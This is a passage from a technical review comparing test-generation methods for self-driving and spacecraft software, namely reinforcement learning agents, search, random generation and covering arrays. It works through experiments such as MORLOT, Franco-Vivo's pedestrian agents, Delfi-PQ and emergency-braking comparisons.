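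The second reason was how MORLOT chose between tables. It usually broke the easiest requirements first and then tried to make the car hit a static object, such as a traffic sign. The reward for this was high because there was often something close to the road, but no run ever succeeded, and MORLOT used the rest of its test budget trying. The reward for making the car miss its destination was no more useful, since it was highest at the start of the route and fell as the car drove on, almost regardless of what the agent did.

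### What a redesigned agent learned

Giamattei and colleagues then simplified the task to a single objective, making the car collide with the vehicle in front, and added a version of Q-learning that used a deep Q-network instead of a table. They again ran each method 20 times per route for four hours. Even with one objective, Q-learning with a table still did no better than random generation. The deep agent caused about twice as many collisions as either of the other methods on the straight road and the right turn. On the straight road, it caused its first collision an hour earlier on average. On the left turn, it did significantly worse than both.

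The left turn exposed a flaw in the reward. The agent earned a small reward at every step for being close to the car, and a million for a collision, but discounting greatly reduces the value of a distant collision. With the original study's discount factor of 0.9, a certain collision 100 steps ahead is worth only $0.9^{100} \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 27$. In the replication, the distance reward for the vehicle in front averaged about 12 per step, and earning 12 at every step indefinitely is worth 120. With these values, staying close to the car is worth more than working towards a distant collision. On the left turn, the deep agent did learn to close the gap, but this seldom led to a collision, whereas on the right turn it usually did.

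Random generation also had an advantage on the left turn that was unrelated to the quality of its tests. Only four of the 17 actions affected the vehicle in front, and they often cancelled each other out, so the vehicle mostly drove straight on. It hit an obstacle directly ahead at the start of the bend and stopped with its tail in the lane, where TransFuser ran into it.

The deep agent's extra collisions were much alike. On the straight road and the right turn, it learned to steer the vehicle into obstacles on the right so that the vehicle partly blocked the lane. TransFuser's failure to avoid a vehicle partly in its lane is a real weakness, but an engineer needs to see it only once. Reinforcement learning tends to produce such repetition because an agent that has found a reliable way to earn rewards gains little by trying anything else. Lee and colleagues obtained variety by starting each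 search from a different encounter and grouping the failures by hand afterwards.

Giamattei and colleagues suggest several improvements. The reward could be the probability of a collision, which depends on speeds as well as distance. The state could use positions relative to the car, so that the agent recognises the same situation further along the road. The agent could also choose larger actions, such as "change lane" or "overtake", and leave the steering to a separate controller.

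### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent to test Interfuser, another end-to-end driving system, on six roads in CARLA. The agent controls other cars through six behaviours, including changing lane and emergency braking. It tries to make Interfuser violate several of five requirements at once: keeping a safe distance, keeping enough time to collision, finishing the route on time, accelerating smoothly and matching the speed of traffic.

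Wu and colleagues compared two deep agents. The single-objective agent receives the average of the rewards for the separate requirements. The multi-objective agent keeps the rewards separate and draws random weights for them at the start of each training run. Both did significantly better than random generation in a pilot study. In the main experiment, the multi-objective agent tended to find more violations and always covered a wider range of scenarios, while the single-objective agent tended to find more severe violations. Averaging may explain the greater severity, since one extreme violation can make up for several mild ones. The changing weights probably increased variety by giving the agent a slightly different goal each time. The differences depended on which requirements Wu and colleagues combined, and in many cases the two agents were about equally effective.

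*Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026) reports a much larger advantage over random sampling. Its deep Q-network edits low-speed scenarios based on campus road tests of the Apollo driving system, changing the distance, relative speed and sideways position of nearby objects. Over five seeds, it reached a scenario worth an engineer's review in 99.83% of attempts, compared with 5.17% for random sampling. The paper calls this evidence preliminary. However, the search stops once a scenario meets conditions the researchers set in advance, so the result shows that the agent learned to meet those conditions but not how many more faults it would find. Fontes and Gay found that studies often evaluate reinforcement learning this way, with measures tied to its own reward.

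It is also unclear how realistic the learned opponents are. Ul Haq and colleagues kept each change small so that the scenarios would be physically possible, but did not require them to be likely. They justify a vehicle drifting out of its lane and back as the behaviour of an incapacitated driver. *Emergency Lane-Change Simulation* (2026) says nobody has established whether people drive like the agents that learn to cut in on the car or follow it. Adaptive stress testing penalises improbable behaviour, but the simulated pilots in its ACAS X tests sometimes steered against a warning before obeying it, which real pilots do not normally do.

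Sparse rewards also remain a problem, according to *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026). An agent rewarded only for collisions learns nothing until it causes one, which may take a very long time if the car drives well. Rewarding near misses lets the agent learn earlier, but can lead to the kind of behaviour that the deep agent showed on the left turn.

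Learning also uses up part of the test budget. In the original MORLOT experiment, a simulation took five minutes on average, so a four-hour run allowed about 48 simulations for both learning and finding failures. The agent spent the first 48 minutes gradually moving from random actions to learned ones, and in the replication even the deep agent did no better than random generation during this period. The Bristol group saved time by learning on a model that ran in under five seconds, although this model had to be built first. In the full simulator, where a test could last five minutes, 300 iterations with one test each could have taken 25 hours.

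A change to the car's software can make a learned policy out of date, because the policy depends on how the car reacts. Ul Haq and colleagues suggest reusing the Q-tables from one version of the software to test the next, which would spread the training effort over several releases, but they left this to future work.

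## High-throughput testing with covering arrays

In high-throughput testing, the tester lists the factors that might matter, such as the weather and the time of day, and divides each into a few levels. A program then produces a covering array, a short table of tests in which every combination of levels of any two factors appears at least once. Stricter arrays do the same for sets of three or more factors. The method needs no fitness function, reward or training.

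### Two meanings of "high throughput"

The name "high-throughput testing" comes from drug discovery, where chemists combine many compounds at many strengths in the hope of a reaction. *Combinatorial Testing* (Kiemele, 2008), a set of slides for a US defence testing conference, gives this origin and uses the name for testing that covers every n-way combination of factors in as few runs as possible. *A Formal Model for Assurance Case Development and Efficient Testing* (Smith, Feather and Huntsberger, 2019), a poster from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), treats "combinatorial" and "high-throughput" as two names for one technique. Most software researchers call it combinatorial testing.

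The term "high-throughput" could also suggest running many simulations in parallel. That shortens the wait for a given set of tests, whereas a covering array reduces the number of tests. If 1,000 machines each take two hours per test, as in the example of Infineon's radar processor, they complete about 12,000 tests a day. Twenty factors with three levels each have about 3.5 billion combinations, and at five minutes per simulation, 1,000 machines would need 33 years to run them all. A covering array of 274 tests can include every combination of levels for any three of those factors, and one machine could run it in a day.

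### Covering arrays and t-way coverage

The invented pedestrian crossing has three conditions with two levels each: day or night, a dry or wet road, and a clean or dirty camera. Four tests cover every pair of levels from different conditions.

| Test | Light | Road | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Clean |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Dirty |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Dirty |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Clean |

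Any two columns contain all four pairs of their levels, so the tests cover all 12 pairs. They cover only four of the eight full combinations, and one of the missing four is a dirty camera at night on a wet road. If the car fails only when all three conditions hold, these tests will miss the fault.

The number of factors in each combination is the array's strength, $t$. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard notation $CA(N; t, k, v)$ for the set of tables with $N$ tests and $k$ factors of $v$ levels each, in which any $t$ columns contain all $v^t$ combinations of levels. The table above belongs to $CA(4; 2, 3, 2)$. Factors can also have different numbers of levels.

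Testers can also measure the $t$-way coverage of existing tests by applying the usual coverage formula to all possible $t$-way combinations.

Kuhn (2024), in *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?*, gives an example with four on/off factors and the tests 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. The factors form six pairs, each with four possible combinations, and the tests cover 19 of these 24 combinations, or 79%. No test has the first two factors both on, for instance. Adding 1100 and 1010 would cover the five missing combinations. Kuhn works at NIST, the US standards institute, which offers free tools for measuring coverage and generating arrays. On its page *Autonomous Systems*, NIST suggests that measuring coverage may be more practical than generating arrays when testing a full system.

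### From 8,100 combinations to 25 tests

Kiemele's main example is a company that wants to know whether its computer parts work together. It has five motherboards, five monitors, and three options each for memory, start-up software, CD drive and printer. There are also two voltages and two screen resolutions. Multiplying these gives

$$5 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 5 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 8{,}100$$

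combinations, but only 291 pairs of levels. Each test contains 28 pairs, one for every pair of factors, and 25 tests are enough to cover all 291.

Covering every pair takes at least 25 tests, because the five motherboards and five monitors form 25 pairs and each test, having one motherboard and one monitor, covers exactly one of them. In general, a covering array needs at least as many tests as the product of its $t$ largest numbers of levels. Kiemele's array reaches this minimum, but covering arrays often do not.

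By the cell-filling formula, random generation would need about 95 tests on average to cover the motherboard and monitor pairs alone. Random generation does better if the tester can leave some pairs uncovered, since 25 random tests would cover about 254 of the 291 pairs (87%) on average. The array's advantage is therefore mostly in covering the last 13%, where random generation is slowest.

*Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2012) describes how covering arrays developed from the similar tables used in designed experiments. A designed experiment estimates how much each factor changes a measured result, such as a car's stopping distance. To separate the effects, the experimenter balances the levels so that one factor does not rise and fall with another. A covering array, by contrast, is used to find combinations that fail, so each combination needs to appear only once.

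In Kiemele's example, making every pair of levels appear equally often for any two factors would take at least 900 tests, because the number of tests would have to be a multiple of 25, 15, 10, 9, 6 and 4. In the 25-test array, each pair of motherboard and monitor appears once, while each pair of voltage and resolution appears between five and eight times. An engineer who compared average results from these tests could easily credit one factor with the effect of another.

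Covering each pair of parameter values only once is risky in a flaky simulator, because the pair counts as covered after one passing run even if it would make the car fail in other runs. Repeating the whole array helps, but running it ten times uses ten times the test budget.

### How the number of tests grows

Adding factors costs surprisingly little. For on/off factors and pairwise coverage, mathematicians have known the exact minimum since the 1970s. $N$ tests can cover up to

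$$k_{\max} = \binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2 \rceil}$$

factors. Six tests are enough for 10 factors, eight for 35, ten for 126 and twelve for 462.

The six-test case is simple to construct. In the first test, every factor is on. Across the other five, each factor is on in exactly two tests, and no two factors have the same pair of tests. Five tests form ten different pairs, so there are ten factors. Any two factors are both on in the first test. Because their pairs differ, each is on at least once while the other is off. Their pairs include at most four of the last five tests, so both factors are off in at least one.

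For other numbers of levels and higher strengths, the exact minimum is usually unknown, but a probability argument gives a size that is always enough. A random test contains a particular $t$-way combination with probability $v^{-t}$, so the expected number of combinations missing after $n$ random tests is

$$\binom{k}{t} v^t \left(1 - v^{-t}\right)^n.$$

If this is below 1, at least one set of $n$ tests must miss nothing, because the number missing is a whole number and its average is below 1. Solving for $n$ gives roughly

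$$n \approx v^t \ln\!\left[\binom{k}{t} v^t\right].$$

The number of factors is inside the logarithm, while the levels and the strength also appear outside it.

| Factors | Levels | Strength | Tests that are always enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 3 | 274 |
| 40 | 3 | 3 | 332 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 1,037 |
| 20 | 6 | 3 | 2,676 |

Doubling the number of factors adds about a fifth to the number of tests, while doubling the number of levels multiplies it by nearly ten. A tester who is unsure whether a factor matters can therefore include it without adding many tests, but should be careful about dividing it into many levels. Good tools usually find smaller arrays than these.

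### Building an array one factor at a time

IPOG, short for in-parameter-order-general, is a widely used algorithm for building covering arrays. It starts with a few factors and adds the others one by one. At each step it greedily chooses whatever covers the most new combinations, without looking ahead.

Suppose a tester has four factors: weather (clear, fog or rain), road (dry or wet), light (day or night) and camera (clean or dirty). A constraint rules out rain on a dry road. That leaves 20 of the 24 full combinations and 29 of the 30 pairs. For pairwise coverage, IPOG proceeds as follows:

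1. It lists every allowed combination of the first two factors. These are clear and dry, clear and wet, fog and dry, fog and wet, and rain and wet, so the table starts with five tests.
2. It adds light to the existing tests. The first gets day. The second gets night, because this covers two new pairs (clear with night and wet with night) and day would cover only one. The third gets night and the fourth day, for the same reason. In the fifth, day and night each cover one new pair, and the algorithm picks day.
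3. It checks for missing pairs. Rain with night has not appeared, so the algorithm adds a sixth test with those two levels. The road is still blank, and the constraint forces it to be wet.
4. It adds the camera in the same way, and this time no pair is left over.

| Test | Weather | Road | Light | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Dry | Day | Clean |
| 2 | Clear | Wet | Night | Dirty |
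| 3 | Fog | Dry | Night | Dirty |
| 4 | Fog | Wet | Day | Clean |
| 5 | Rain | Wet | Day | Dirty |
| 6 | Rain | Wet | Night | Clean |

Six tests is the minimum, since weather and light alone form six pairs. In test 3, a clean and a dirty camera would each have covered two new pairs, and the algorithm happened to choose the dirty one. Choosing the clean one would have left the pair of dry road and dirty camera uncovered after six tests, so a seventh would have been needed. For strength 3, IPOG starts with all combinations of the first three factors and counts three-way combinations instead of pairs.

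### Impossible combinations

If an array is built without the constraint, deleting impossible tests afterwards can leave allowed combinations untested. For example, if test 6 had a dry road, deleting it would remove the only test with rain at night. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an array under constraints as a set of allowed tests that covers every allowed combination. In its example, a constraint on operating systems, browsers and networks leaves 34 of 36 combinations, and nine tests cover all valid pairs.

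Constraints can also combine to rule out pairs that nobody listed as forbidden. If rain never occurs with a dry road, and the car never drives on a wet road with its traction control off, then rain never occurs with traction control off. A generator that does not derive this implied constraint will treat the pair as a coverage hole and keep searching for a test that covers it.

Serra and colleagues explain that finding the smallest pairwise array for on/off factors is easy without constraints but becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Most tools therefore use heuristics like IPOG. Serra and colleagues developed the first exact method for the constrained problem based on integer programming, in which a solver finds whole numbers that satisfy a set of equations and inequalities. They also built a faster heuristic that often finds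 the smallest array. Both matched or beat the methods they were compared with, but they apply only to pairs of on/off factors, and most driving factors have more than two levels.

### Finding the combination behind a failure

A failing test does not show which combination caused the failure. Suppose the car fails test 3 in the table above and passes the other five. Test 3 contains six pairs. The pair of night and a dirty camera also appears in test 2, which passed, so it is probably harmless, but the other five pairs appear only in test 3.

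The tester can narrow these down by changing one factor at a time. If the car still fails after a change to a wet road or to daytime, but passes after a change to clear weather or to a clean camera, the cause is probably fog combined with a dirty camera. This takes four extra tests, nearly as many as the original array. JPL's *Combinatorial Testing Is Super-humanly Efficient And Thorough* describes reserving C5.0, a program that learns decision trees, for a summary diagnosis after engineers have debugged the failures.

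As with delta debugging, a flaky simulator can lead the tester to the wrong pair. One failure can also hide another. If the car crashes three seconds into a test, anything planned for the tenth second never happens, although it is still listed as covered in the array.

### Do most failures involve only a few factors?

The case for low-strength arrays rests on evidence that most software faults depend on only one or two conditions. NIST examined 15 years of US medical device recalls and counted how many conditions each software fault required. A fault that appears when pressure is below 10 requires one, and a fault that also requires volume above 300 requires two. Kuhn reports that 65% of the faults required a single condition and 96% required at most two.

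NIST and others later studied web browsers, servers, databases and network software. The share of single-factor faults varied widely, but no failure involved more than six factors. According to Qin and colleagues' summary of several of these studies, pairwise tests could detect over 70% of faults and three-way tests about 90%. The pairwise figure is well below the 96% for medical devices, so the medical-device result may not hold for other software.

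Kuhn also notes that software with more testing or more users has fewer single-factor failures, since people have already found the easy ones. A driving system that has been tested for years may therefore need covering arrays of higher strength than a new one. The studies also have a selection effect, because they count only failures that somebody triggered and explained. A fault that requires eight conditions might remain in a program for years without appearing in any report.

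NIST says that covering all five-way to seven-way combinations can give high assurance. For Tahir and Alexander's CARLA generator, which has one factor with 12 levels and eight with six, pairwise coverage takes at least 72 tests and six-way coverage takes at least $12 \times 6^5 = 93{,}312$. At five minutes per test, one machine would need most of a year to run the six-way tests, while 1,000 machines could finish in about eight hours. Testing at high strengths therefore requires parallel execution as well as covering arrays.

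More direct evidence comes from Qin and colleagues, who compared 295,624 test suites for eight open-source projects. They found that the share of value combinations a suite covers is a valid predictor of how well it detects faults. Neither this study nor the fault counts concerned self-driving cars.

### Learned perception and continuous motion

The finding that failures usually depend on only a few factors makes sense for ordinary programs, whose "if" statements usually check only a few variables at a time. A neural network that recognises pedestrians has no such statements, and its output depends on thousands or millions of pixel values at once. The factors on a tester's list, such as fog or a dirty camera, describe the image only roughly. Two images with the same factor levels can differ in a shadow or reflection that affects the network's output.

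Kuhn agrees that neural networks are different, but argues that this makes combination coverage more useful. A network's code stays the same whatever it has learned, so code coverage is a poor measure of how it handles rare inputs. Combination coverage measures the inputs, which at least shows which conditions the tests included.

Kuhn's evidence is a study of networks that detect aeroplanes in satellite images. The researchers described each image by 12 features and divided each feature into three ranges. A network trained on 21,151 images of Southern California did worse on images of Northern California, but a network trained on 10,849 images of Northern California did not do worse on the southern ones. Pair coverage may explain the difference, because about 12% of the pairs in the northern images were missing from the southern set, while only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from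 the northern set. This fits the idea that networks fail on unfamiliar combinations, but it is one comparison between two datasets, and Kuhn says the link to accuracy needs much more work.

The accidents that NIST cites also suggest that covering pairs of factors is not enough. In one fatal crash, a car in autonomous mode failed to brake for a lorry, and four factors contributed: the lorry's white colour, its height, its angle to the car and the bright sky behind it. If each factor had three levels, an average of one random test in 81 would include this combination. A set of 25 random tests would have about a 27% chance of including it, and a pairwise array of the same size would not guarantee it either. A four-way array would, but only if somebody had thought to list the lorry's height as a factor.

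Continuous motion raises a different problem, because the tester must divide it into discrete levels. On the invented road, the requirement to avoid the pedestrian applies only if the pedestrian steps out during one second of an 11-second drive. A tester might divide the drive into early, middle and late. The critical second falls in the late third, which lasts about 3.7 seconds, so a random moment in that third has only a 27% chance of falling within it. The array would show "late" as covered in combination with night, rain and every other condition, even if no test had checked the requirement. Dividing the drive into 11 one-second levels would fix this but greatly enlarge the array.

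An array also guarantees only macro coverage, because it fixes the car's surroundings but not how the car responds to them. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies combinatorial testing to the static part of a scenario, such as the road layout. It describes exhaustive exploration of the dynamic part as infeasible because a scenario can develop in too many ways.

The order of events is easier to handle. NIST also has a tool for sequence covering arrays, which are sets of tests that include every order of any chosen number of events. For pairs, one sequence of all the events and its reverse are always enough. Covering every order of any three events takes at least six tests, and covering every order of any five takes at least 120. These arrays could suit a system like the handover robot, whose behaviour depends on the order of the person's actions, as long as the constraints exclude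 orders that make no sense.

### Uses in driving

Many driving studies use a covering array only for the broad choices and leave the exact values to another method. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* describes a procedure in which the array picks an interval for each parameter. Random sampling then picks a value within the interval, often weighted by how common each value is on real roads. A clustering algorithm groups the sampled values, and the centre of each group becomes a test. This only partly solves the problem of coarse levels, because a dangerous value may be far from any centre.

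NIST lists more than a dozen applications of combinatorial methods to autonomous systems. Li, Tao and Wotawa started from an ontology, a formal description of the things on a road and how they relate, and converted it automatically into factors, levels and constraints. The resulting covering array supplied abstract tests, which they turned into concrete ones for a simulator. Madala, Do and Avalos-Gonzalez used IPOG to generate operating conditions for a highway scenario in which another car cuts in. Gladisch and colleagues at Bosch used the combinations missing from image datasets to decide which images to collect next.

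Klück, Li, Tao and Wotawa (2023) compared covering arrays with search-based and random test generation on automated driving functions. All three methods could reveal faulty behaviour. Covering arrays of strength 3 found every type of fault in the study, whereas the other two methods did not do so in all experiments.

Someone still has to choose the factors, levels and strength. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the criticism that combinatorial testing has no systematic way to determine what coverage is meaningful. An array also gives a trivial combination the same weight as a dangerous one. SwRI, a research institute in Texas, faced test spaces of up to hundreds of thousands of scenarios and scored each scenario by the importance of its parts. Its sampler favours high-scoring scenarios but keeps some randomness. This approach loses the array's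 coverage guarantee but runs more of the tests on scenarios that engineers consider important.

### The planner on the ASTERIA satellite

Covering arrays suit spacecraft software better than driving in one respect, because many of the software's choices are discrete. ASTERIA was a CubeSat, a small satellite made of standard cube-shaped units. After its main mission, JPL used it to try out MEXEC, a program that plans the spacecraft's activities and adjusts them as conditions change.

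Smith and colleagues combined three methods to check that MEXEC would not endanger the satellite. They used an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence, to decide where to concentrate. This led them to focus on how MEXEC interacted with the operators and the flight software, because they judged that standard checks already dealt well with MEXEC's own software. They then did a hazard analysis of 26 possible interactions, considering what would happen if an action was wrong, missing, too early or too late. In one case, an operator could upload a set of tasks that was unsafe if carried out in a certain way. The remedy was to check the tasks for unsafe execution paths before uploading them.

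The third method was high-throughput testing, which Smith and colleagues extended to statecharts, diagrams of a component's states and the transitions between them. If a component first takes transition T1 or T2, and later U1 or U2, two tests can cover all four transitions, for example T1 then U1, and T2 then U2. However, these tests would miss a fault that occurs only when U2 follows T1. Pairwise coverage requires all four combinations. The tester adds constraints so that the generator produces only valid paths through the diagram, then generates paths that cover every pair. Ten such choices, all independent, would give 1,024 possible paths, but six tests would cover every pair.

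According to the JPL poster, the approach as a whole uncovered potential issues and high-throughput testing provided efficient test suites. The poster does not give the number of tests or compare them with another method. In *Software Assurance of Autonomous Spacecraft Control*, Smith, Feather and colleagues (2020) credit the useful results to the hazard analysis, which confirmed existing safeguards, drew attention to one that needed particular care, and identified hazards that could arise if later experiments used more of MEXEC's abilities. The analysis took only six meetings of about an hour each with the engineers. ASTERIA therefore shows that engineers can apply covering arrays to a real spacecraft planner, but it is not evidence that the arrays find more faults than other methods.

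This JPL project is very probably the source of the only high-throughput paper in Tahir and Alexander's review. The review's reference entry for that paper is garbled. The title, "A hybrid method of assurance and testing for improved confidence in autonomous space systems", closely matches the project's aim. But the entry lists the first author as Gambi, who wrote another of the reviewed papers, on testing self-driving cars, and the venue as a road transport conference. The same conference and volume appear in the entry for a paper by Rocklage on self-driving cars. Details from other entries most likely ended up in this one.

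The review also makes the method look rarer than it was. NIST's list includes four papers from 2017 to April 2019 that apply combinatorial testing or covering arrays to automated vehicles, but none is among the 89 papers on Tahir and Alexander's longer list.

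## The four families compared

A tester choosing between the four families has to consider what each one requires, how much effort and computation it takes, and how much confidence a run with no failures justifies. The table describes the families in their basic forms, though many practical tools combine them.

| | Pseudo-random | Search-based | Reinforcement learning | Covering arrays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
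| The tester supplies | Parameters, ranges and usually some rules | An encoding and a fitness function | States, actions and a reward | Factors, levels, constraints and a strength $t$ |
| Feedback used | None | Scores of earlier tests | Observations during the run, and rewards | None |
| Guarantee | A bound on the failure rate, if the tests match real use | None | None | Every allowed combination of levels of any $t$ factors appears |
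| Cost per test | One simulation | One simulation, or several if scores are noisy | One simulation, plus a share of the training | One simulation |
| Running in parallel | All tests at once | One generation at a time | Limited during training, easy afterwards | All tests at once |
| Interactive tests | Poor, unless the tester writes reactive rules | Fair, if the encoding includes such rules | Good | Poor |
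| Typical way of failing | Misses rare conditions and long sequences | Produces near-copies, or stalls on flat scores | Earns rewards without finding new faults | Misses faults that depend on unlisted factors or exact values |

Guarantees matter most when no test fails. If every test in a covering array passes, the system has passed at least one test with every listed combination. If 1,000 random tests all pass, the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, provided the tests resemble real use. A search or trained agent that finds no failures supports no such conclusion, because it ran most of its tests near the best early scores and the failures may lie elsewhere.

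Simulating a test usually takes far more computation than choosing it, so the methods differ mainly in how many extra simulations they need. An agent that trains on 300 simulations and then produces and runs 100 tests uses four simulations per test. If it produces and runs 3,000 tests, the figure falls to 1.1.

An evolutionary algorithm with a population of 40 can use at most 40 machines at once, because it must finish one generation before breeding the next.

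Random generation can also be used during a run, for instance to give a pedestrian a new direction every second. But these directions don't depend on the car, so they seldom suit what it is doing.

### Six kinds of pedestrian on one road

Franco-Vivo compared six kinds of agents for controlling simulated pedestrians on the straight 99-metre road that Chance and colleagues had used. A test was useful if a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision, and the test ended when this happened. Each kind of agent controlled one to five pedestrians, in five runs of 100 tests, and fixed seeds gave every kind the same starting positions.

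| Agent | How it chooses | Useful tests, one pedestrian | Computing time | Useful tests, five pedestrians | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks a random action with a set probability, otherwise repeats its last one | 3.8% | 0.7 ms | 22.8% | 8.2 ms |
| Constrained random | Starts crossing at a random moment | 5.6% | 0.7 ms | 29.8% | 7.9 ms |
| Proximity | Crosses when the car comes within a set distance | 11.2% | 2.8 ms | 38.6% | 10.4 ms |
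| Election | As proximity, but the pedestrians vote and only one crosses | 11.2% | 2.8 ms | 34.0% | 10.9 ms |
| Q-learning | Takes the action with the highest learned value | 16.0% | 5.0 ms | 40.2% | 13.3 ms |
| Model predictive control | Predicts what will happen next and replans at every step | 14.1% | 10.3 ms | 37.0% | 24.6 ms |

With one pedestrian, Q-learning produced useful tests over four times as often as random generation, but it is less clear that learning was necessary. The proximity agent, which only checks how far away the car is, achieved 70% of Q-learning's rate with one pedestrian and 96% with five. With 500 tests per agent, chance could easily explain the five-pedestrian gap between these two agents, as well as the one-pedestrian gap between Q-learning and model predictive control. The figure of 14.1% can't be exact, since 14.1% of 500 tests is 70.5.

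With five Q-learning pedestrians, at least one produced a useful test 40% of the time. If they had succeeded independently, the rate would have been 58%, so adding pedestrians helped less than expected. They probably tend to succeed in the same tests, since they all react to the same car.

Whether the extra computing matters depends on how long each simulation takes. Per millisecond of computing, constrained random generation produced about two and a half times as many useful tests as Q-learning with one pedestrian. But if each simulation takes five minutes, a few milliseconds are negligible, and a useful test takes about 31 minutes with Q-learning and over two hours with random generation. Franco-Vivo gives no separate figure for Q-learning's training time, which would narrow this gap.

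The order was almost reversed for situation coverage. With few pedestrians, random generation scored highest, and the agents that made the most deliberate decisions scored lowest. This is partly because random pedestrians wander into more varied positions. It is also because a test ends once a pedestrian steps out usefully, so agents that are better at producing useful tests lose more coverage. For example, if a full drive passes through 11 situations, one per second, a test that ends after six seconds misses the last five.

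With one pedestrian, however, 84% of Q-learning's tests were not useful and so did not end early. Ending useful tests early can have reduced its simulated time by at most 16%, and the wandering probably mattered more. The problem would not have arisen if each test had continued after being recorded as useful.

Franco-Vivo also scored how natural the pedestrians' behaviour was. Model predictive control did best, closely followed by Q-learning, and the two random agents did worst. Franco-Vivo did not consider whether the car passed or failed, so the results compare how often the agents challenged the car fairly but not how many faults they would find.

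### Satellite software at Delft

In *Use Reinforcement Learning to Generate Testing Commands for Onboard Software*, Li (2022) tested the communications board of Delfi-PQ, a very small satellite built at Delft University of Technology. Each test was a sequence of commands sent to the real board. In one experiment, Li tried to increase the processor's load, measured in clock cycles per pass through the board's scheduling loop. In another, Li tried to reach as many as possible of 630 marked branches in the code.

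The methods included random generation, a genetic algorithm, tabular Q-learning, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, in small steps. The table gives results for sequences of commands chosen from 58 that Li wrote.

| Method | Average load | Time to level off | Branches reached, of 630 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
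| Random | 900 | No improvement | 242 on average, 267 at best | 26 minutes for ten runs |
| Genetic algorithm | 4,500 | 4.1 hours | 260 on average, 269 at best | 57 minutes |
| Q-learning with a table | 1,400 | No improvement | 170 | No improvement |
| PPO | 4,000 | 30 minutes | 260 | 186 minutes |

The same command could produce quite different loads on different tries. The genetic algorithm's best sequence scored 18,360 during the search, but only 2,000 to 4,000 when Li repeated it ten times. The algorithm had kept a score that was high by chance, which often happens when a search runs in a flaky simulator. PPO instead learned a rule for choosing the next command, and its load stayed between about 3,500 and 4,500.

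Both methods did far better when they assembled their own short commands. Each reached a load of about 15,000, but PPO took 44 minutes and the genetic algorithm nine hours. The genetic algorithm's best sequence now gave fairly consistent results, scoring between 13,200 and 17,000 on repeats, so PPO's main advantage here was speed. A version of PPO whose network also received a graph of the program's branches reached about 20,000 in two hours.

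For branch coverage, the simple methods were the better choice. PPO took three hours to reach roughly the coverage that the genetic algorithm reached in one. Random generation did almost as well in 26 minutes, although it used sequences of 512 commands and the other methods used 128. With 128 commands, it covered 225 branches on average and 236 at best.

Li concludes that reinforcement learning suits non-deterministic settings and that random or genetic methods suit deterministic ones. The results fit this, but coverage was not fully deterministic either. A single command reached anywhere from 8 to 18 branches, although repeats of a whole sequence varied only between 256 and 266. The two experiments also had different goals, because every command earns some reward for load, while coverage rewards only new branches, which become rarer as a sequence goes on. The experiments therefore cannot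 separate the effect of noise from the effect of the goal.

Li also reused a trained agent on an older version of the software with 22% fewer marked branches. The agent produced a load of about 15,000 from the start, whereas a new agent began at 8,000 and needed 2,000 steps to reach the same load. A genetic algorithm that started with its best earlier sequence averaged about 10,200 after 44 minutes. A learned policy can therefore remain effective after a substantial software change, at least when the goal is to overload a processor.

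The experiments had no proper checker. Li found three bugs and one unexplained fault because the board stopped replying or sent replies that the test bench could not read. These are too few to rank the methods by the faults they find.

### Covering arrays and search on emergency braking

Neither study included covering arrays. *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared covering arrays with a genetic algorithm and random generation on two prototype emergency braking systems. All three methods used the same parameters, values and constraints. The genetic algorithm's fitness function favoured tests with a short time to collision.

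Klück and colleagues distinguished five types of crash: hitting the vehicle in front, and hitting either of two pedestrians with the front or the side of the car. The table's figures for random generation and the genetic algorithm are averages over ten sets of tests.

| Method | Tests per set | Failures, system 1 | Crash types, system 1 | Failures, system 2 | Crash types, system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
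| Random | 978 | 39 | 2.8 | 34 | 3.1 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 970 | 198 | 3.3 | 397 | 3.4 |
| Pairwise array | 978 | 36 | 4 | 77 | 5 |
| Three-way array | 21,418 | 1,851 | 5 | 1,898 | 5 |

With about the same number of tests, the genetic algorithm found over five times as many failures as the pairwise array, but fewer types of crash. On system 1, the search concentrated on one pedestrian who was much easier to hit because parked vehicles could hide them. The genetic algorithm is more useful for collecting many examples of a known weakness, and the array for finding out what kinds of weakness exist.

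The three-way array used 22 times as many tests as the pairwise one. On system 1, the ten random sets together also found all five types, with only 9,780 tests. On system 2, they missed front collisions with the second pedestrian, which occurred 286 times in the three-way array. At the array's rate, 9,780 random tests would have produced about 130 of these collisions, so the random generator must have rarely produced the conditions for them, possibly because it discarded draws that broke a constraint. Discarding draws this way can make some kinds of test much rarer than others.

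The pairwise array found this collision just once, and Klück and colleagues ran only one such array, so another array of the same strength might have missed it.

### Generators outside the four families

The families overlap. Reinforcement learning is a kind of search, since it tries options, scores them and favours those that score well. It also does not have to act during a run. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* describes Learning to Collide, a tool that uses reinforcement learning to choose a scenario's parameters, which is usually done with an evolutionary algorithm.

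*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) divides the methods into two groups, naive search (sampling and combinatorial testing) and guided search (optimisation and learning). This division matches the "feedback used" row of the comparison table and avoids the question of whether reinforcement learning counts as search. But it doesn't account for whether a test can react to the system under test, which made a large difference on the Bristol road. The proximity agent reacts to the car without learning, so neither classification has an obvious place for it.

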